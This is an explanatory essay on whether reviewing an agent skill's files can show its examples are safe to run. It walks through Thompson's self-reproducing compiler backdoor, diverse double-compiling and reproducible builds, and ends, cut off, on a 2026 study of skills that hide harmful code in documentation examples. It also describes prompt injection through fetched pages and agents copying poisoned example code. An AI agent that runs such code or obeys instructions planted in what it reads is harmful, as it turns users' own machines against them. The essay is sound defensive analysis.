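# Trusting trust for agent skills: can reading a skill show that its examples are safe to run?

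## What an agent skill contains and what a reviewer reads

An agent skill is a folder of instructions and supporting files that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or cleaning up a spreadsheet. The agent consists of a language model, which reads and writes text, and an agent framework, the program that gives the model access to files, a command line and the network, and enforces permissions. The model proposes a command and the framework runs it. A skill gives the model instructions, usually with examples, and sometimes includes ready-made programs.

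Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published it as an open standard that December. On 22 October 2026 it gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the standard by then, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. It also reports 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones, in the foundation's post of the same day, *Agent Skills*, identifies the million as listings on a single registry, skills.sh. Security guidance for people who write and install skills was still an item on the proposed roadmap.

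Many people who install a skill did not write it, but they can check it first by reading its files, which are mostly plain text. Reading may not be enough, though. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson argued that inspecting source code cannot rule out a backdoor planted by the tools that turn it into a running program. The examples in a skill also pass through tools before they do anything. How far Thompson's argument applies to skills depends on what the skill's folder contains and what an agent does with it.

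### The folder and its loading stages

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires one file, named SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that must give the skill's name (at most 64 characters) and a description of what it does and when to use it (at most 1,024 characters). Most of the optional header fields are administrative, such as the license, but the experimental "allowed-tools" field affects safety because it lists tools that count as pre-approved. In a framework that honours this field, the skill's author can decide which commands run without the agent asking the user.

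The instructions follow the header and can take any form. The recommended contents are step-by-step directions, examples of inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. Three optional folders can sit beside SKILL.md. The scripts folder holds executable code, references holds further documentation, and assets holds templates, images and data files. Authors may add any other files.

An agent does not read all this at once. It loads a skill in stages, to save space in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time:

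1. At startup the framework shows the model the name and description of every installed skill, at a cost of about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one).
2. When a task matches a description, the agent loads the full instructions in SKILL.md, ideally under 5,000 tokens.
3. The agent opens the other files only when the instructions point to them and the task needs them.

In the second stage, most frameworks leave the matching to the model's judgement instead of using a keyword rule, according to *How to add skills support to your agent*, Agent Skills' guide for framework developers. In the third stage, when the instructions call for a script, Claude runs it and receives only the output. The code "never enters context", according to Anthropic's overview of skills.

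A reviewer and an agent read different things. A reviewer in a hurry opens SKILL.md, reads the prose and skims the code blocks. The agent reads all of SKILL.md but may see only part of a reference file. Anthropic's guide for skill authors warns that Claude sometimes previews just the first hundred lines of a file it reached through another file. The agent may also run a script that neither it nor the reviewer has read. The examples may not be in SKILL.md at all. *Agent Skill best practices*, the guide for Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, tells authors to move detailed examples into the references folder.

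Staged loading reduces how much an agent reads, but a reviewer still has to read every file in a skill, because there is no way to know which ones a future task will load. Anthropic said at the launch that the amount of material an author can bundle is "effectively unbounded". A company with a modest internal library can manage this review. Jones describes one, Brainlabs, where people review each employee's skill before it goes out to colleagues' agents. Public marketplaces are much larger. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites one with more than 631,000 skills and no mandatory security review.

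### How an example becomes a command

An agent's model has a skill's examples in its context window when it composes its next command, and language models tend to reproduce patterns from their context. Suppose a user asks how many sales each region made. The request matches the description of a spreadsheet skill, so the agent loads SKILL.md, which includes a command that does nearly what the user wants. The model copies the command, substituting the user's file name and column number. The framework runs it and adds the output to the context window, where it affects the next step. Qu and colleagues observe that coding agents treat examples in skill documentation as trusted reference implementations, and they built an attack that exploits this behavior.

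Skill authors are supposed to rely on this habit. Anthropic's guide sorts instructions by how much freedom they leave the model. For a database migration, where a small deviation can do damage, the sample instruction is to run exactly one command and add no flags. For generating a report, the sample is a code template with the note "customize as needed". A reviewer can read the exact migration command that will run if the agent follows the instruction, but the report template is only the starting point for a program that the model will write later, for data the reviewer has never seen.

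*MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing defences, likens skills to the packages that programmers install from registries such as npm, because in both cases a stranger's work runs on the user's machine. The comparison is fair but incomplete. A program that depends on an npm package calls the package's code as published, whereas an agent often runs its own rewritten version of what the skill's author wrote.

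An agent runs code with the permissions that the framework and the operating system allow, which on a personal computer can be much the same as the user's own. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, skills have the same network access as any other program on the computer, according to Anthropic's overview. Skills that run through Anthropic's API, the service that developers call from their own software, cannot install packages and have no network access, so an example that could leak a file from a laptop would fail there.

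### "Safe to run" as a claim with conditions

The same text can be harmless in one place and harmful in another, so safety depends on more than the text. A documented example is a command, code block or configuration template that a skill offers as a model to follow. It is *safe to run* for a particular agent on a particular machine if running it there does nothing the user would object to, provided the trusted base works as assumed. The *trusted base* is everything that the conclusion that the example is safe depends on.

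The standard here is whether the user would object, so it covers accidents as well as malice. A careless command that overwrites last year's accounts fails, as does one that steals passwords. The answer can also vary between users, since uploading a spreadsheet to a shared drive may be exactly what one user wants but a breach of contract for another.

Careful reading can at best show that an example is harmless if the trusted base works as expected. Whether it does is harder to establish, and reading the skill helps little because most of the base lies outside the skill's folder. Two examples can look equally harmless even though one relies on far more things outside the folder working correctly.

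The agent itself belongs to the base. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), a study of malicious skills, calls the agent "semi-trusted", meaning that it has no ill intent and faithfully executes the skill it receives. Such an agent will carry out a poisoned instruction as readily as a good one. But without some faithfulness, reading a skill would be pointless, because a reviewer could not predict from the text what the agent would do.

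A reviewer also has to assume that the agent loads the same file the reviewer read. The Agent Skills guide for framework developers allows a framework to reread SKILL.md at each activation, which picks up any edits made since the last one. It also describes a convention that a skill in the project folder overrides one of the same name in the user's personal folder. Someone could review their personal copy, then open a downloaded project and get the project's version. The guide recommends logging a warning when names clash, and suggests loading project skills only from folders the user has marked as trusted.

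### Three examples from a spreadsheet skill

Suppose a well-meaning author writes a skill called spreadsheet-tools. Its SKILL.md contains three examples, all harmless when written.

**Example A** counts the sales in each region, using programs already on the machine:

```bash
cut -d, -f3 sales.csv | sort | uniq -c
```

The first program extracts the third column of the file, the second sorts the entries, and the third counts how often each one occurs. A reader who knows these programs can account for the whole line. It reads one file, prints a list, leaves the user's files alone and has no reason to contact the network. Beyond the text, the reader must assume that:

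- the names "cut", "sort" and "uniq" lead to the standard programs on this machine, since a shell can be set up to run something else under a familiar name;
- those programs, the shell and the operating system do what their documentation describes;
- the agent loads the SKILL.md that the reader reviewed, and runs this command or one that differs only in the file name and column;
- the framework hands the command to the shell unaltered.

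Thompson's argument bears on the second assumption. Nothing in the skill could confirm or refute it.

**Example B** lists the sheets in an Excel workbook, and first installs a package to read the format:

```bash
pip install openpyxl
python3 -c "import openpyxl; print(openpyxl.load_workbook('sales.xlsx').sheetnames)"
```

This is ordinary practice. Anthropic's guide for authors presented a similar line, with no version number, as a good example of being explicit about dependencies, and a help page from Anthropic notes that Claude and Claude Code can install packages from the standard Python and JavaScript repositories when they load skills. The reader of Example B needs every kind of assumption that Example A needed, now applied to Python and its installer, and several more:

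- the installer contacts the package index the reader has in mind, and the index delivers the genuine package;
- nobody who can publish a new release of openpyxl, or of anything it depends on, publishes a harmful one between the review and the run;
- the code in those packages is harmless, both when the installer sets them up and when Python imports them.

The visible text is two lines long, and most of the code that runs is somewhere else. That code depends on the date, and also on the machine, because the installer normally keeps a suitable copy if one is already there. Agent Skills' *Using scripts in skills* advises authors to pin versions, meaning to specify an exact release, so that a command behaves the same over time. Pinning protects against changes in future releases, but the reader still has to trust the chosen release unless somebody reads its code too.

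**Example C** contains no command at all:

```text
Before formatting a report, fetch the current style rules
from the project's help page and follow them.
```

An author can have an honest reason to link to a live page, since rules change and the link saves updating the skill each time. But the reader has to assume that the page will contain nothing objectionable whenever an agent fetches it, which means trusting whoever controls the page at that moment, its server and the connection to it. The reader must also assume that the agent receives the same page a person sees in a browser. Even a thorough reading of the page today doesn't show what it will contain later. For this reason, Anthropic's overview singles out skills that fetch outside data as a particular risk.

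A further assumption concerns how the model handles what it fetches. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that a language model processes, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attack works because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

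In Example C, the skill already tells the agent to obey the page, so an attacker who gained control of the page would not need to disguise instructions as data. Example A has a milder form of this risk because its output includes any text in the third column, and a spreadsheet from a stranger could contain a sentence addressed to the agent. Copying the style rules into the references folder of spreadsheet-tools would make Example C much easier to review, but the author would have to update them by hand.

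## Thompson's compiler backdoor

The sort program in Example A began as source code, text that a programmer can read. A compiler, itself a program, translates that text into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run. Few people can make sense of a large binary, so someone checking a program normally reads its source and assumes that the compiler translated it faithfully. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that this assumption can fail without leaving a trace in any source file. Thompson, who built Unix with Dennis Ritchie at Bell Labs, first gave the paper as his Turing Award lecture in October 1983.

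### The idea in the Multics review

The idea was about ten years old by then. In 1972 the US Air Force began a security review of Multics, a Honeywell operating system that many users shared at once. The resulting report, *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974), discussed "trap doors", now called backdoors, which are hidden behaviour that someone plants in a program and can trigger later. An attacker who patches a binary leaves no trace in the source, but the patch disappears when someone recompiles the program.

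Karger and Schell saw that an attacker could get around this by altering the compiler to insert the trap door whenever it compiled a part of the system's core. The Multics PL/1 compiler was itself written in PL/1, so the alteration could also reinsert itself whenever someone recompiled the compiler. They estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their own break-ins, which had cost less than $4,000.

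Karger and Schell (2002) recalled in *Thirty Years Later* that the Pentagon's contract obliged Honeywell to deliver the source code, so that the Pentagon could recompile the system and get rid of any patched binaries. A trap door of this kind in the compiler would have defeated that precaution. Karger and Schell only described the attack. Thompson later built it, and in his lecture he credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document". Karger and Schell sent him a copy of their report, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

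### Three stages

Thompson starts with an old programming exercise: write a program whose output is an exact copy of its own source. The difficulty is that a program which prints a text has to contain that text, and the instruction to print it is then one more thing to print. The solution is to store the body of the program once, as data, and use it twice. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, gives a one-line example in Python:

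```python
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The part in quotation marks is a template for the whole line, and "%r" marks where the template itself goes. The print command inserts the template there, so the output is the same line, character for character. Thompson also relies on two other properties of such programs. Another program can easily write one, and a program of this kind can include any amount of extra material, which it copies along with everything else.

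The second stage concerns compilers that compile themselves. The C compiler was written in C, where "\n" in text means a new line. The compiler must replace those two characters with the machine's number for a new line. Its source code can define "\n" as "\n", without giving the number, because the binary that compiles it already contains the number.

Somebody must have supplied the number at some point, and Thompson shows how with "\v", the code for a vertical tab, whose number is 11. At first the compiler rejects any source that uses "\v", including its own. The programmer therefore writes the number out once, compiles, installs the new binary, and then takes the number out again. Slightly simplified, the two versions of the line are:

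```c
if (c == 'v') return 11;      /* the first time */
if (c == 'v') return '\v';    /* ever after */
```

The later version compiles, and every new binary gets the 11 from the binary that compiled it. The number no longer appears in the compiler's source. Thompson says this is as close to a "learning" program as he has seen. The example is harmless, but part of a compiler's behaviour can pass from binary to binary in this way with no record in the source.

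In the third stage, Thompson used the same method to pass on something harmful. He altered the compiler to mistranslate one program, the Unix login command, which checks passwords. The resulting program accepted each user's real password and also a fixed password that Thompson knew, so he could log in as any user.

This alteration would not have lasted long by itself. Thompson remarks that even a casual look at the compiler's source would have raised suspicions, and if he had just deleted the alteration from the source, the next recompilation would have produced a clean compiler. He therefore added a second alteration, which detects when the compiler is compiling its own source and inserts both alterations into the result. This required the self-reproducing program, because the inserted code has to include a copy of itself. He compiled the altered source once, installed the binary, and restored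 the clean source. After that, anyone who recompiled the compiler from clean source got an altered compiler, and anyone who compiled login with it got a login program with a backdoor.

### Thompson's code, run again in 2023

For decades most people knew the attack only from the lecture. At a conference in March 2023 Thompson mentioned that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked for it. Russ Cox, a programmer who led the development of Google's Go language for more than a decade, asked. Thompson emailed him the files, and Cox ran them on an emulator of the Unix of the mid-1970s. He compiled the compiler several times, with these results:

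| Source that Cox compiled | Compiler that he used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean compiler source | Clean | Clean compiler, 10,724 bytes |
| Altered compiler source | Clean | Altered compiler, 12,918 bytes |
| Clean compiler source | Altered | Altered compiler, 12,918 bytes |
| Clean login source | Altered | Login program with the backdoor |

The same clean source file produced two different compilers, one 2,194 bytes larger than the other. Cox built the altered compiler once from altered source and once from clean source. The two versions differed in six bytes, only because the binary recorded the name of the source file. After one more round of compiling, the old and new compilers matched exactly. Cox then installed the altered compiler, rebuilt the compiler and login from clean source, and logged in to the administrator's account with Thompson's password.

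The program consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script that prepares them. Thompson's code only changes a few lines of text as the compiler reads them in, whereas Cox had expected it to work deep inside the compiler. It does not work on the version of Unix released in June 1974, and its files are dated June 1975, so Cox's best guess is that it dates from early 1975, more than eight years before the lecture.

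Cox also wrote a modern version of the backdoor for the Go compiler. After he restored the clean source and rebuilt the compiler from it, a program that should have printed "hello, world" still printed "backdoored!". Any compiler built with an earlier copy of itself has the same weakness, unless somebody checks the result in some other way.

### How a group at Bell Labs noticed

Thompson tried the backdoor on colleagues. The group behind PWB, another version of Unix inside Bell Labs, took a copy of his compiler. This was easy because the group always had to fetch a new compiler binary along with the new source. John Mashey, who used the affected machines, explained in a 1982 post that the language was changing so quickly that an old compiler could seldom compile the newest compiler source. *Need trojan horse info* (Plotnick, 1983) preserves his post and an account by Ritchie.

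According to Thompson (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, the compiler then grew by one byte when the group recompiled it, and by another byte the next time. The group experimented with it until they broke the self-reproduction. The growth came from a bug in Thompson's code, which lengthened the stored copy of the code slightly in every generation. The version that Cox ran does not have the bug, and Thompson did not keep the buggy version.

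The witnesses disagree about the rest. Thompson was not sure that the group ever understood what they had found. Mashey thought they had, and gave a different clue, a function that was in the binary's list of internal names but nowhere in the source. Linderman (2021), replying to Thompson in the same email thread, remembered that a colleague found the name with a standard tool for listing such names, possibly because the extra byte had made him look. In Ritchie's account, the backdoor lasted several months, until someone happened to copy over a binary from another system. Cox compared many accounts and found that they all agree the compiler never spread beyond this group.

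Both clues were in the binary, so reading the source would not have revealed the backdoor. Both also came from mistakes Thompson made. Mashey believed the group would never have found the backdoor if Thompson had not been lazy and put the extra code in its own function. People can therefore find such a backdoor by accident, but this episode is poor evidence that they would find one written by a more careful author.

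### The argument step by step

Thompson did not set out his reasoning formally. It comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. What a running program does depends on its source code and on the compiler that translated it.
2. Someone can alter a compiler so that it mistranslates one chosen program and translates other programs correctly.
3. Someone can alter it further so that, given its own clean source, it produces a compiler with the same alterations.
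4. Reading cannot distinguish between two situations in which the reader sees the same text.

*Conclusion:* Reading the source of a program and of its compiler, however carefully, cannot by itself rule out a backdoor in the running program.

Let *C*(*s*) be the binary that a compiler *C* produces from source *s*, and let *k* and *p* be the clean sources of the compiler and of login. A clean compiler *H* reproduces itself from *k*, so *H*(*k*) = *H*. The altered compiler *A* also reproduces itself from *k*, so *A*(*k*) = *A*. But *A*(*p*) contains the backdoor and *H*(*p*) does not. Someone who has read both *k* and *p* and watched the compiler rebuild itself exactly still does not know whether the machine has *H* or *A*.

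The argument combines three claims of very different strength, and they need separating before anyone applies them to skills.

The weakest claim is that a program's behaviour depends on both its source and its translator. This is true even without an attacker, since an ordinary compiler bug can also change what a program does. It holds wherever one program turns text into action. Thompson says he could have picked any "program-handling program", and names assemblers, loaders and the microcode inside a processor. The shell that runs Example A and the Python interpreter that runs Example B also fit this description. A language model that turns a skill's prose into commands arguably does too, though it is much less predictable than a compiler.

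Clean source code does not show that a translator is safe, because the binary on the machine may not have been built from that source. Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* recounts a 2015 case involving Xcode, Apple's tools for building iPhone apps. Attackers posted a modified copy of Xcode where developers in China were likely to download it, and it added malicious code to every app built with it. At least two widely used apps ended up containing the code. The developers could not have found it by reading the source code they had written.

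The strongest claim is that the alteration reproduces itself, so rebuilding the compiler from clean source does not remove it. A compiler with only the login alteration would translate its own clean source correctly, and one rebuild would fix the problem. The self-reproduction claim also has the narrowest application, because it requires a tool that people use to build its own next version. That condition is missing when an agent copies the cut command out of SKILL.md. The first two claims are enough to show that a reader of the skill relies on tools that the skill's text doesn't describe.

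### What the argument leaves open

Reading is still useful. Thompson needed the self-reproducing code because someone might read the compiler's source. If nobody had, the login alteration alone would have been enough. Careful reading rules out attacks that are visible in the text, so an attacker has to tamper with something else. In Example A, the remaining risk is that the shell or one of the three standard programs misbehaves.

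Turning down a particular skill because of that remaining chance would usually gain the user nothing, since a backdoored shell would be on the machine with or without spreadsheet-tools and would be just as dangerous if the user typed the same command by hand. The exception is a skill whose author knows about the backdoor, because harmless-looking text in the skill could trigger it, much as Thompson's password triggered his.

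The argument also does not show that a backdoor is likely, because its premises concern only what someone *can* do. Ritchie promised that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained such a backdoor, and Cox rejects a long-standing rumour that the altered login program had escaped from Bell Labs. The lack of known cases is only modest evidence that such backdoors are unlikely, though, because a successful one goes undetected.

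Better evidence comes from what attackers do instead. Cox wrote in 2023 that no one needs "Ken's backdoor" because "there are far easier ways to mount a supply chain attack" (an attack on software before it reaches its users). Cox was surprised that the program is only 99 lines long, but an attacker also has the harder task of getting an altered compiler onto the machines where people build important software and keeping anyone from noticing. Thompson had the advantage of working alongside people who expected new compilers from him.

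Karger and Schell used an easier method themselves. During their review, they planted a disarmed trap door in Multics by patching a binary on the development system, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. Nobody discovered it until about a year after their report came out, even though the report contained a hint.

Cox's main modern example is the attack on xz, a compression package that many Linux systems include. From late 2021, an attacker using the name Jia Tan sent the project small, honest improvements, while other accounts, also the attacker's, pressed its unpaid maintainer to hand over control, which he gradually did. In early 2024 the attacker released a version with a backdoor into the service that handles remote logins. The developer Andres Freund caught it within weeks because that service was using more processor time than it should. Cox guesses that two years of a competent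 engineer's full-time work would cost less than a million dollars, and developing the backdoor code perhaps another million. An earlier attacker, on a JavaScript package called event-stream, had simply asked the author whether he wanted someone to take over.

The xz attacker exploited a gap between what people review and what they run, without tampering with the compiler. The lines that activated the backdoor during the build were in the packaged release but not in the project's public source repository, so only someone who read the release could have noticed them. Attacks like this one fall between Thompson's, where no source file shows the backdoor, and an openly malicious script, because the evidence exists but is not in the copy that reviewers look at.

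Freund found the attack almost by accident, and Cox allows that people may have missed others. Still, an attacker who can get in by offering to help has little reason to go to the trouble of subverting a compiler. Thompson's kind of attack could become more attractive if defenders closed off the easier routes.

### How far Thompson's moral goes

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." This is the most famous sentence in the lecture, and it goes well beyond what he had demonstrated.

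Thompson's moral is strict because of the word "totally". A programmer who had written every line of the login program would still have got the backdoor after compiling it with Thompson's compiler. To satisfy the moral, the programmer would also have to write the compiler, the tools that built the compiler, and so on down to the microcode. Nobody works like this. Cox points out that programmers now run strangers' code all the time, "whether the trust is warranted or not". As a rule for deciding what to run, the moral would exclude practically all software, so it doesn't help anyone choose between two programs or two skills.

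The argument also has a logical gap, because the demonstration shows only that reading source is not enough. The conclusion "write it all yourself" depends on the further assumption that no other kind of check is available. David A. Wheeler, who developed a test for subverted compilers that rebuilds them with a second, independent compiler, rejects that assumption. In *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, he observes that everybody has to trust other people for almost everything. In his view, Thompson had exposed a narrower problem, the lack of a practical way to verify independently that a binary corresponded to its source.

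A reader who posts as paulj disputed this with Wheeler in *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"* (2013), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN. He argued that Thompson used the compiler only to illustrate a general point about trust. Checking one compiler against another, he said, means trusting the other one or writing it yourself, and assuming that nobody has subverted both. He concluded that people must build the whole system or trust whoever supplied the parts, as Thompson had said. Wheeler answered that people had a third option, routine in other fields, of having several parties check each other, as auditors check a company's accounts. The attacker would then have to subvert all of them in the same way, often without knowing which ones the defender will choose.

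paulj is right that trust does not vanish, and Wheeler doesn't really claim that it does. But the moral treats all trust in other people's code as equally unfounded, and that seems wrong. Relying on one unexamined binary is a much weaker position than relying on the assumption that several unrelated teams have not made the same secret change. The PWB group's experience counts against the moral too, in a small way. They had not written the compiler, and they still found evidence that something was wrong with it, by looking at the binary.

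The demonstration supports the narrower conclusion that source code, however clean, is evidence about a running program only if there is also some reason to think the tools translated it faithfully. Rereading the source cannot provide that reason, but an independent rebuild might, as might confidence in the people who supplied the tools, which Thompson's subtitle suggests is perhaps more important.

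## Diverse double-compiling and rebuildable toolchains

Diverse double-compiling checks whether a compiler binary matches its published source without anyone having to read the binary. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in a few sentences on a mailing list in 1998. Wheeler worked out the details and tried them on a small compiler in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), which first appeared at a conference in 2005. His doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), added formal proofs and harder tests.

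### The procedure

As before, *C*(*s*) is the binary that compiler *C* produces from source *s*, and *k* is the clean source of the compiler. The suspect binary *S* supposedly came from *k*, but it could be either the clean compiler *H* or Thompson's altered compiler *A*. The tester also needs a second compiler, *T*, that comes from somewhere else and can compile *k*.

1. Compile *k* with *S*. The result, *S*(*k*), should be identical to *S*. If it isn't, the tester does not yet know how to reproduce *S* and has to sort that out first.
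2. Compile *k* with *T*. This gives a new compiler, *B* = *T*(*k*).
3. Compile *k* again, this time with *B*, to get *B*(*k*).
4. Compare *B*(*k*) with *S*(*k*), bit for bit.

*B* and *S* will normally be very different files, because different compilers generate different machine code. Wheeler's web page corrects readers who think the test expects two unrelated compilers to produce the same binary. The dissertation illustrates this with a program that prints the result of 2+2. Two C compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries print 4. *B* and an uncorrupted *S* are likewise two binaries of one program. That program is a compiler, so its output is another binary, and both should produce the same one from the same input. The second compilation is necessary because *T*(*k*) still reflects how *T* generates code, whereas *B*(*k*) does not.

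If *S* is the clean compiler, then *B*(*k*) = *H* = *S*(*k*), and the files match. If *S* is Thompson's compiler, *B*(*k*) is still *H*, because the altered compiler was not used to make it, but *S*(*k*) is *A*. With the files from Cox's rerun, comparing their sizes would be enough to detect the mismatch.

Many compilers are not built with a copy of themselves. The dissertation covers this case, which the 2005 paper did not. If an older "parent" version built the suspect, the tester compiles the parent's source with *T* and then uses the result to compile the suspect's source.

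### What a match proves

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to prove that if the files match and certain assumptions hold, the suspect binary corresponds to its source. That is, the binary always behaves as the source specifies, provided the machine running it works correctly. A second proof shows that an untampered compiler will pass the test under normal conditions, so a mismatch means that some assumption is false. The tester can't tell from the mismatch alone which one, since the cause could be a backdoor, an ordinary bug or a date stamp in the file.

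The main assumptions are:

- **Source.** The tester has the source of the suspect compiler and of its parent, and knows the settings that went into the original build.
- **Language.** *T* gives the source the meaning its authors intended, including any nonstandard features they used.
- **Determinism.** The compiler that the source describes produces the same output every time it gets the same input. *T* itself need not be deterministic, and it can be slow or generate code for another kind of processor.
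- **Independence.** *T*, the machines and the comparison program contain nothing that would affect this particular test in the attacker's favour. *T* could even have a backdoor, as long as it has no effect on these two compilations.

Independence is the hardest assumption to establish. Cox does not assume it, and concludes that if the outputs match, the two compilers are either both clean or both backdoored in the same way. Wheeler accepts that the test is more like a legal proof than a mathematical one. A tester can strengthen the evidence by repeating the test with more compilers, and can also choose *T* after the attack has happened or write a private one.

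John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in the 1980s that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, which is a well-known reason to doubt arguments from independence. Wheeler replies that their result concerns honest mistakes. Two teams may make the same mistake on a difficult part of a specification, but they are very unlikely to write the same self-reproducing backdoor by accident. I see no weakness in this reply for accidents, but it does not help against an attacker who has access to both compilers.

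Replacing the suspect compiler with *T* would leave everyone dependent on *T*, with nothing to check it against. *T* may also be too slow or too limited for daily work.

A match also doesn't show that the source itself is harmless. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015, which for a time quietly added calls that collect usage data to the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling would not normally detect a feature like this if it were in the compiler's source, because the compiler would still match its source. An attacker could also put a self-reproducing backdoor into the source of one version and delete it from the next. A reviewer who read only the latest source would miss it, so the dissertation recommends repeating the test for every release.

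### Wheeler's tests

Wheeler ran the procedure on four compilers:

| Compiler under test | Second compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tcc 0.9.22, a small C compiler | gcc 3.4.3 | Match, after repairs to two faults in tcc |
| Small Lisp compiler, clean | clisp | Match |
| Small Lisp compiler with a login backdoor | clisp | Mismatch |
| C compiler of GCC 3.0.4 | Intel's icc 11.0 | Match, after a repair to the build process |

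The tcc test in the 2005 paper failed at first because of two bugs in tcc, not a backdoor. One bug made tcc write some instructions in a longer form than necessary when it had been compiled by itself. The other left two bytes with unpredictable values whenever tcc stored a certain kind of number. Once Wheeler had worked around both bugs, the files matched. This showed that a real compiler could pass the test, but it was weak as a security check because gcc had also built the first tcc in the series, so a backdoor in gcc could have affected both of the files being compared.

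The Lisp compilers are the only pair that Wheeler knew included a malicious compiler. Wolfgang Goerigk wrote them to study Thompson's attack. Both could reproduce themselves and compiled an ordinary factorial function correctly. The test distinguished them, and a listing of the differences showed the code that looked for the login program.

GCC was a much larger job. Wheeler had to use the same folder name as in the original build, because the compiler stored it in the binary. He also found that the build process copied a support library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, so the finished compiler mixed the output of two compilers. After he corrected this, the rebuilt compiler matched the original bit for bit. But he had built that original himself for the experiment. He and a colleague had tried to recreate the GCC that came with the Fedora version of Linux, but Fedora had not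 recorded enough about how it was built, so the compiler that Fedora's users ran went unchecked.

### Go's chain of compilers

The Go team avoided depending on a compiler that must compile itself. Go 1.4, written in C, compiles Go 1.5, which compiles Go 1.6, and so on. Anyone can start from Go 1.4, build each later version in turn and compare the result with the official binary. Cox concludes that this chain cannot conceal a backdoor that exists only in a binary.

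That is true of the Go binaries, but the chain still begins with a C compiler. A backdoor in that compiler would have to recognise Go 1.4 and survive every later version, which would be difficult, and a tester could check for one by starting again with a different C compiler. Someone also has to review the source of every version in the chain. The Go team has published programs that rebuild the tools, and has used them to verify one version of Ubuntu's Go tools without running Ubuntu.

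### Reproducible builds

All these comparisons require reproducible builds, in which the same inputs always give identical output. Builds often differ because the binary includes the time, the folder or the user's name. Removing or standardizing these details lets several parties rebuild a program separately and compare the results.

Comparing independent rebuilds catches an attacker who tampers with a binary on one company's build server. On its own, it does not catch Thompson's attack, because everyone who rebuilds login with the same altered compiler gets the same result. It also would not have exposed the xz attack to someone who rebuilt from the tampered release.

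The Linux distribution Debian has gone furthest in making reproducibility a rule. In May 2026, Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian now keeps out of its next release any new packages that nobody can reproduce and any updates that break reproducibility. Gevers added in a follow-up that there would be exceptions. The check covers the binaries that Debian ships to users. According to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, more than 98% of packages had already been reproduced on every type of processor.

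The Python package index, which supplies openpyxl in Example B, is far behind. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, summarises a study by Jens Dietrich and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced a file identical to the published one in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. Most of the differences were probably harmless. Using rules to discount such differences, the researchers could accept 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source, but anyone who relies on those figures has to trust the rules too.

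Software can also stop being reproducible over time. The same report describes how Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid app store had once reproduced. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those came out identical. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. So the best time to rebuild software and record a successful result is when it comes out.

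### Starting from a very small binary

Even a reproducible build needs a binary to start with. Bootstrapping projects try to make that binary so small that a person can check it by hand. The first program does little more than turn typed numbers into machine code. It builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds the next, until the chain reaches a full C compiler. Wheeler lists several such efforts. The builder-hex0 developers have gone from a minimal starting program to a simple operating system kernel and then to a C compiler. GNU Mes, which includes a small C compiler, helped halve the opaque binaries from which the Guix system builds itself. In January 2026, Laurent Huberdeau presented a C toolchain that starts from the standard Unix shell language, which has many independent interpreters.

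Bootstrapping and diverse double-compiling work well together, since bootstrapping reduces the binaries that people must trust and diverse double-compiling can check those that remain. The developers of GNU Mes built it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got the same binary each time. Wheeler welcomes this as the first public use of his method by anyone else, but points out that the three systems had much in common, including GCC. The developers later added a different C compiler, tcc.

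All of these projects still rely on a processor, which could contain its own backdoor. The same test applies to chips in principle, but it requires showing that two chips are equal, which is much harder than comparing two files.

### What this does for source review

Reading the source of the sort program in Example A shows what sort is supposed to do. If independent parties have reproduced the binary and checked the compiler, the reader also has good reason to believe that the program on the machine does the same. Wheeler describes this as turning an intractable problem into "a normal review process". Somebody still has to do the review, but a backdoor now has to be in text that a reviewer can find.

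Users do not need to repeat the tests. Wheeler suggests that organisations with the necessary skill could publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of files) for each binary and source that they have matched. A user would then only have to compare the installed program's hash with the published one.

How much these tests help a skill depends on what its examples run. They help Example A most, because it uses a few standard programs with public source. They help Example B less as long as most Python packages do not rebuild identically, and it also needs a pinned version. They do not help Example C, because it has no program to rebuild. The tests also do not cover the language model that adapts an example before running it. Whether comparing several models could serve the same purpose is a separate question.

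## The 2026 experiment with malicious documentation examples

An independent rebuild can show that the programs in Example A match their source code, but it doesn't protect against a harmful example. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues measured how often agents run harmful examples. They created 1,070 skills with malicious code in the documentation and tested each one on eight combinations of framework and model. The shells and interpreters were ordinary, so the harm came from the skills' own text.

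### How the attack works

Agents tend to copy a skill's examples, and the attack exploits this. The attacker adds harmful code to an otherwise useful example, and the agent copies that code into the program it writes and runs for the user. Qu and colleagues call this "Document-Driven Implicit Payload Execution", where the payload is the harmful code.

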